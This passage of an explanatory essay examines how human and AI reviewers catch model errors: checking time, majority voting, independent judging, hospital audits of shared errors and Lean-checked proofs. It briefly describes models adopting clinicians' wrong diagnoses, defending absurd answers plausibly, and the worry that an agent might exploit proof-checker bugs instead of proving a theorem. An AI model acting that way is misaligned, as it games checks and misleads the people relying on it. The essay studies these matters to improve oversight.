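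The physics problems had numerical answers, so the experts could establish who was right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about work that may have no such answer. They expect more capable agents to design more elaborate experiments and, in time, to write most of the assessments of whether the next AI system is safe. These assessments might look like human ones at first but gradually come to depend on unfamiliar concepts. Some might use rules of thumb that an AI system has learned from patterns in more data than any person could read.

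This is a prediction, and people may be able to learn unfamiliar concepts. Mathematicians regularly learn definitions that nobody had thought of when they were students. Software can also check some proofs that no person could follow, but a safety assessment includes judgements that software cannot settle in the same way.

When a model does a task at which nobody is competent, reviewers miss its errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them, whether or not the errors resemble human mistakes. The errors are alien in one sense, because no competent person would have made the argument, but that comparison means little when there is no competent person to compare with.

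One missed error may also produce many others. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents may eventually invent the measures researchers use to judge other agents' work. If a measure of honesty has a flaw that nobody notices, every later project aimed at improving scores on it will inherit the flaw. A reviewer could check each of those projects carefully and find nothing wrong.

### More output and less checking

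More capable agents also do more between reviews. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent's plans, tool choices and exchanges with other programs accumulate faster than anyone can read them. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

Reviewers may also check less because they rarely find anything. This can be a sensible decision. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should spend checking a draft that contains at most one important error. The reviewer's chance of having missed an error falls steadily with time, but each extra minute is worth less than the one before. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the best checking time is

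time = a × ln(q / q*), where q* = a / (c − r)

Here a is the average time needed to find an error when there is one, c is the time lost if an error escapes, and r is the time needed to fix an error before release, all in minutes. When q is below q*, checking is not worth the time.

Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that escapes review leads to 600 minutes of lost time. In that case q* is about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to four models of different quality.

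| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Miss rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 3% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

A better model saves the reviewer time, but the same share of drafts goes out with an error until the model is good enough to need no checking. As the model improves, the miss rate rises from 3% to 85% even though the reviewer makes the best decision every time. A rising miss rate therefore does not prove that reviewers have become careless or that errors have become harder to recognize.

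Reviewers miss more errors if they trust the model too much. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer thinks that only 1% do. The reviewer will spend less than a minute on each draft and let through errors in about 8.5% of all drafts, ten times as many as a reviewer who knew the true rate would.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that could look up figures in company accounts. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewers this, none of the 40 drafts went out with an error. When Lijo instead told them the rate was 3%, they made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers fixed the error every time they looked up a line that exposed it.

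The experiment tested one model and provides no direct evidence about people. Its results also departed from the formula in one respect, because the reviewers usually checked either everything or nothing, and those that checked everything caught every error. But the Moses experiments and studies of visual search are separate evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

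When reviewers check less, they find it harder to catch both human-like errors and alien errors that blend in. If they skim everything, they may miss both at about the same rate. But they seem likely to still read a few difficult passages closely, in which case they will miss more of the alien errors in the rest of the text.

Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell and colleagues refer to the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. A programmer who stops writing code may forget the subtle rules that a difficult section depends on, but will probably still recognize an if–else statement with the same instruction in both branches. Loss of skill should therefore matter most for errors that take expertise to recognize, which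 include many human-like ones.

### Three directions the errors could take

These changes could lead to three situations. In the first, models lose their oddities, and most of the errors that remain are ones people also make. In the second, capability stays uneven, so models keep failing on easy tasks while they solve increasingly hard ones. In the third, models do work that people cannot judge. Researchers could tell these situations apart by looking at which tasks the errors occur on and how a reviewer responds to a single error shown on its own.

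| | Convergence on human errors | Persistent jaggedness | Errors beyond human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors fall | Mostly on tasks people find hard | Also on tasks people find easy | On tasks few or no people can do |
| Wrong answers | Often the same as people's | Rarely the same as people's | Few or no human answers to compare |
| A reviewer who sees the error on its own | Often still accepts it | Usually recognizes it at once | Cannot tell whether it is an error |
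| Harder kind to catch | Human-like | Alien | The distinction hardly applies |

There is some evidence for each. The grid puzzles and the students' questions suggest convergence, the failures on easy questions suggest jaggedness, and the corrected physics solutions are an early sign of work that is hard for people to judge. All three could also occur together. An agent that writes a research report might repeat a mistake common in the field, miscopy a number from a table and rely on a derivation that no one on the team can follow.

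To tell whether errors are becoming more human-like or more alien, researchers would need harder questions for each new model, because better models make too few mistakes on the old ones. GPT-4 made only six mistakes on Hagendorff and Fabi's 200 questions, already too few to analyse. Researchers might choose questions so that each model gets about a fifth wrong. People would get more of the harder questions wrong too, which could by itself increase the overlap between human and model errors, so researchers would also have to compare the specific wrong answers that people and models give.

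The third direction would be the hardest to notice, because if reviewers report fewer errors each year, the models may be improving or the reviewers may no longer be able to recognize the errors. Planting errors in the work could reveal that reviewers have become less attentive, but people can only plant errors they understand. Evidence of other errors would have to come from later results, such as an experiment that fails or a stronger model that finds a fault in work everyone had accepted.

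## Making errors more human-like or changing how they are checked

Schneier and Sanders propose two remedies for the mismatch between AI errors and the checks people use. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, which existing checks would catch, or organizations could build new checks for the mistakes models already make.

### Training models to make human-like mistakes

The training would resemble RLHF, with a larger penalty for mistakes that people find harder to understand. If it worked as intended, errors would fall mostly on difficult material and come with some sign of doubt, so reviewers would find them where they usually look for human errors. But the errors might also become ones the reviewers would make themselves, and lose the oddities that now make some of them noticeable.

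The result depends on which property of the errors the training changes. The table again uses the invented reviewer who closely reads 90% of the difficult steps in a document and 30% of the easy ones. When reading closely, this reviewer misses 40% of errors with human-like content and 5% of the others. When skimming, they miss 25% of absurd errors and 90% of the rest.

| Miss rate by content and place | In an easy step | In a difficult step |
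|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 19% | 7% |
| Alien, but blends in | 64.5% | 13.5% |
| Human-like | 75% | 45% |

An alien error that blends in has a miss rate of 64.5% in an easy step. Moving it to a difficult step cuts the rate to 13.5%. If training also turned it into a common human mistake, the rate would be 45%. If training turned it into a common human mistake but left it in the easy step, the rate would rise from 64.5% to 75%.

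Absurd errors would be the worst ones to make more human-like. The reviewer misses 19% of them in easy steps, but would miss 45% if they became common human mistakes in difficult steps. A penalty on unintelligible mistakes would fall mainly on absurd errors, so it would help only if the model learned to give the right answer instead.

The 13.5% is probably optimistic, since a reviewer may not know enough about a difficult step to recognize even a strange error in it. A designer would still want errors to occur where humans tend to make them, up to a point, because reviewers check difficult material most closely. But the benefit comes from removing errors from easy steps. Developers can do this by making models more accurate on easy tasks, and they have no reason to add errors on hard ones.

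A designer who wants reviewers to catch a model's errors would not want those errors to have human-like content, because a reviewer may believe it. Human-like presentation is desirable if the model admits doubt in the right places, but not if it writes like an expert throughout. The cause of an error matters less, though a model that goes wrong for different reasons than its reviewer is less likely to fail on the same cases.

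In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) give another reason to keep AI errors different from human ones. A person and an AI system together can do better than two people or two AI systems, even if one of them is much less accurate, provided their errors are only weakly correlated. Making the AI's errors more human-like would strengthen the correlation and reduce this benefit.

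But Steyvers and Kumar also note that people may not find an AI's answers useful if they differ too much from their own. A doctor might dismiss a correct diagnosis because it seems bizarre. This is a good reason for a model to explain its answers in familiar terms, but it doesn't require the model to make familiar mistakes.

### Checks that do not depend on suspicion

Reviewers can catch even an elementary error in polished work by looking up sources and running tests, if they check everything and not just the parts they doubt.

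A law firm that looks up every case cited in a draft will find any invented ones, however real their names sound. Looking up every factual claim would catch popular myths too. But looking up citations won't reveal that a case was omitted, and a checker will find that the draft misdescribes a real case only by reading the judgment.

Tests catch strange and familiar bugs alike because they compare what a program does with what it should do, whatever the code looks like. But they miss cases their author didn't think of. A developer who forgets about IPv6 when reading code will probably also forget to test for it, and a model that writes both the program and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both. A second person who writes tests from the customer's original request, without seeing the code, is less likely to repeat that misunderstanding.

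Schneier and Sanders also suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. People would soon lose patience with this, but that isn't a problem with a model. The method works best against errors that depend on chance or on a particular wording, which are often alien.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. If a reviewer asks five times and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong about 16% of the time. But if the model gives that wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 84% of the time. A misconception the model absorbed from its training data will therefore tend to survive this check.

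Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found a similar limit when they ran models 20 times on each case. They gave the models notes from an imaginary inexperienced clinician that recommended some harmful next steps. The models repeated 54.6% of the moderately harmful recommendations and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones. Keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut these figures to 23.0% and 5.3%, but left in the harmful recommendations that the models repeated most consistently.

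A reviewer can also ask the model to check its own work. Schneier and Sanders think this helps somewhat, but warn that a model may defend a ridiculous answer with a plausible explanation. Reading the explanation might make a reviewer more inclined to accept the error.

### Judging separately

If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the model's, any difference between the two gives them something specific to investigate, even if the model's answer reads well. This protects their judgement from automation bias and helps them catch any error they would not have made themselves, including basic mistakes. But they have to do the whole task themselves, which takes a lot of time.

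The model's judgement needs the same protection. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians each diagnose up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view.

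The result mentioned earlier comes from this trial. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the trial, compares the model's output in both groups with the initial answers of the physicians who had answered first. The 3% is therefore how often the model produced all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses without having seen them. The percentages amount to about 14 cases and one case, so they are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They count agreement on both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

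When a model copies a clinician's wrong diagnosis, it no longer works as a check on that diagnosis. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the clinician was wrong about 95, and the model was right about 80 of those. Suppose the model sees the clinician's diagnosis first and adopts it for 20 of the 80. The number of cases where both are wrong rises from 15 to 35, and in the additional 20 the model's answer seems to confirm a mistake it would otherwise have contradicted.

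The reviewer's and the model's opinions look independent because they come from different sources, but one has shaped the other. Everett and colleagues note research that links models' tendency to agree with users to RLHF, since raters may prefer answers that agree with them. If so, the kind of training Schneier and Sanders suggest to make errors more intelligible could also make models more likely to repeat a reviewer's errors.

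Newer models copy clinicians' errors less. Lopez and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. When the clinician's notes omitted the correct diagnosis, the share of cases in which the models listed it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason at length, showed no meaningful change. In three models, saying that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes.

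When an expert's notes included the right diagnosis, all 21 versions listed it more often, by 20.4 points on average. Some of that gain came from copying the notes. A hospital that measured only accuracy might therefore show the model every clinician's notes and lose an independent check on the clinicians who are wrong.

Having clinicians answer before seeing the model's analysis did not make them more accurate in Everett's trial. They scored 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the analysis first, and the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The model alone scored about 90% and physicians without it scored 75%, so relying on it usually helped. Answering first should help mainly when the model is wrong, and the trial did not report those cases separately.

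The clinician's and the model's judgments are most independent when both work from the same case without seeing each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending any disagreement to a second clinician who also judges independently and, ideally, trained elsewhere.

But nobody calls a second clinician when the first one agrees with the model, so a mistake they both make goes unchecked. A hospital could also send a random sample of the cases where they agree to someone trained elsewhere. This would be one of the few ways to find misconceptions that the clinicians and the model share.

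### Auditing the overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a model fail together before they start using the model. Their audit works as follows:

1. The hospital decides in advance how accurate the model must be and how many joint errors it will tolerate, with a stricter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm.
2. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer.
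3. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information.
4. They score both answers against a standard chosen beforehand, and sort the cases into those that both got right, only the clinician got wrong, only the model got wrong, and both got wrong.
5. They compare the share of joint errors with the share expected if the errors were independent, overall and for different types of case.
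6. They repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model, since the first round cannot show how people respond to its answers.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, for instance, limiting joint errors to 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. In their example of 1,000 patients, independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases, so the limit is about 0.86%. The model fails because the confidence interval for the observed share of joint errors starts at 0.9%, just above the limit.

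If the interval includes the limit, the audit is inconclusive, and the hospital must examine more cases or restrict how it uses the model. This will happen often. A clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000 cases.

Joint errors are rare. In 1,000 cases, an independent pair would make about seven, but it would pass only with two or fewer, because only then is the top of the confidence interval below the limit. Fifteen or more would be a clear failure, and three to 14 would be inconclusive. In 20,000 cases, the pair would make about 142 joint errors on average and could pass with up to 145.

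Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases for every model they consider, let alone do it again after each update. A looser limit would be easier to test, and it might also be more realistic because some cases are hard for everyone. All five language models in the earlier comparison with physicians would have exceeded a limit of 1.2, yet adding a physician's diagnoses improved every model's results.

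A clinician and a model that fail the audit may therefore still help each other, but the hospital cannot assume that their errors are independent when it estimates how many will go undetected. Evaluators should also record which wrong diagnoses each one gave, to see whether shared misconceptions are responsible for the failure.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that if the overlap is concentrated in certain types of case, a hospital could use the model only for other types. Schneier and Sanders similarly recommend confining AI systems to decisions that suit their actual abilities, much as organizations avoid giving important decisions to people who make erratic mistakes.

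After adopting a model, the hospital should regularly recalculate, on a sample of cases, how much the model's errors overlap with clinicians' errors. A new version can be more accurate overall but less useful alongside clinicians if more of its remaining errors fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Clinicians may also come to defer to the model. Amoei and colleagues suggest that, between audits, reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs, such as an unsupported citation, answers that change from one run to the next or an unusual illness, instead of checking a fixed share of all cases.

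### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, software can check a proof so that reviewers don't have to guess where a mistake might be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof-checking software that Tao recommended. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break.

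The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Lean relies on a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic. The kernel checks simple steps as strictly as hard ones, so it would reject the claim that all odd numbers are prime even if the surrounding argument looked expert.

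De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, observe that mathematicians' proofs are often full of gaps and unstated assumptions, with the occasional small mistake, and depend on background that readers share. Human readers fill in the gaps and use their experience to decide which parts need care. A computer-checked proof, by contrast, can't leave any gaps.

The kernel itself could contain a mistake. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug.

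A similar hope failed in the experiment with 27 versions of a program, but the safeguards are stronger here. Every checker has to accept the proof, not just a majority. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that their method cannot accept a false result, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that any remaining fault in the first of these, con-leche, is most likely to be in the software that turns its code into a running program. The second, con-ron, uses a different programming language with its own such software, which is very unlikely to have the same fault. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both checkers and four other kernels accepted a rewritten version of the proof only 76,000 lines long.

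People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers can look right but be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the faulty statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

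People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker is more dangerous. Suppose someone restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by four, a case that Fermat could already prove. Every kernel would accept a correct proof of it, even though most of the theorem was missing.

Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main result in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume it did.

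People had settled the formal wording of the Riemann hypothesis before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement written for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which specialists in Lean and number theory have examined carefully. After Alpöge's announcement, volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement, so the part that people had to read was short.

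How much people need to check depends on the definitions behind a statement, not on the length of the proof. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry. Its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a garbled version of the theorem would probably be false. But a working proof is less useful for ruling out a version that is true but too weak.

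A correct proof may also leave mathematicians with little understanding of why the theorem is true. Tao said at a congress in July that even the people who prompt an AI to produce a very long proof may not understand it, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Rubinstein has been using AI to help write a guide to the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. The second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 assumptions it does not prove, for which a reader must turn to the Lean version.

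Similar software can check that a program meets a formal specification, but the specification can contain the same misconceptions as any other human writing. Suppose a payroll manager wrongly believes that the contract requires time and a half for holidays, and writes that rule into the specification. A model then writes a program and proves that it always pays time and a half for holidays. The proof rules out a swapped digit in an hourly rate or a strange instruction in an obscure part of the code. It can't show that the contract requires double pay, and a manager who sees that the program has passed may be less likely to reread the contract.
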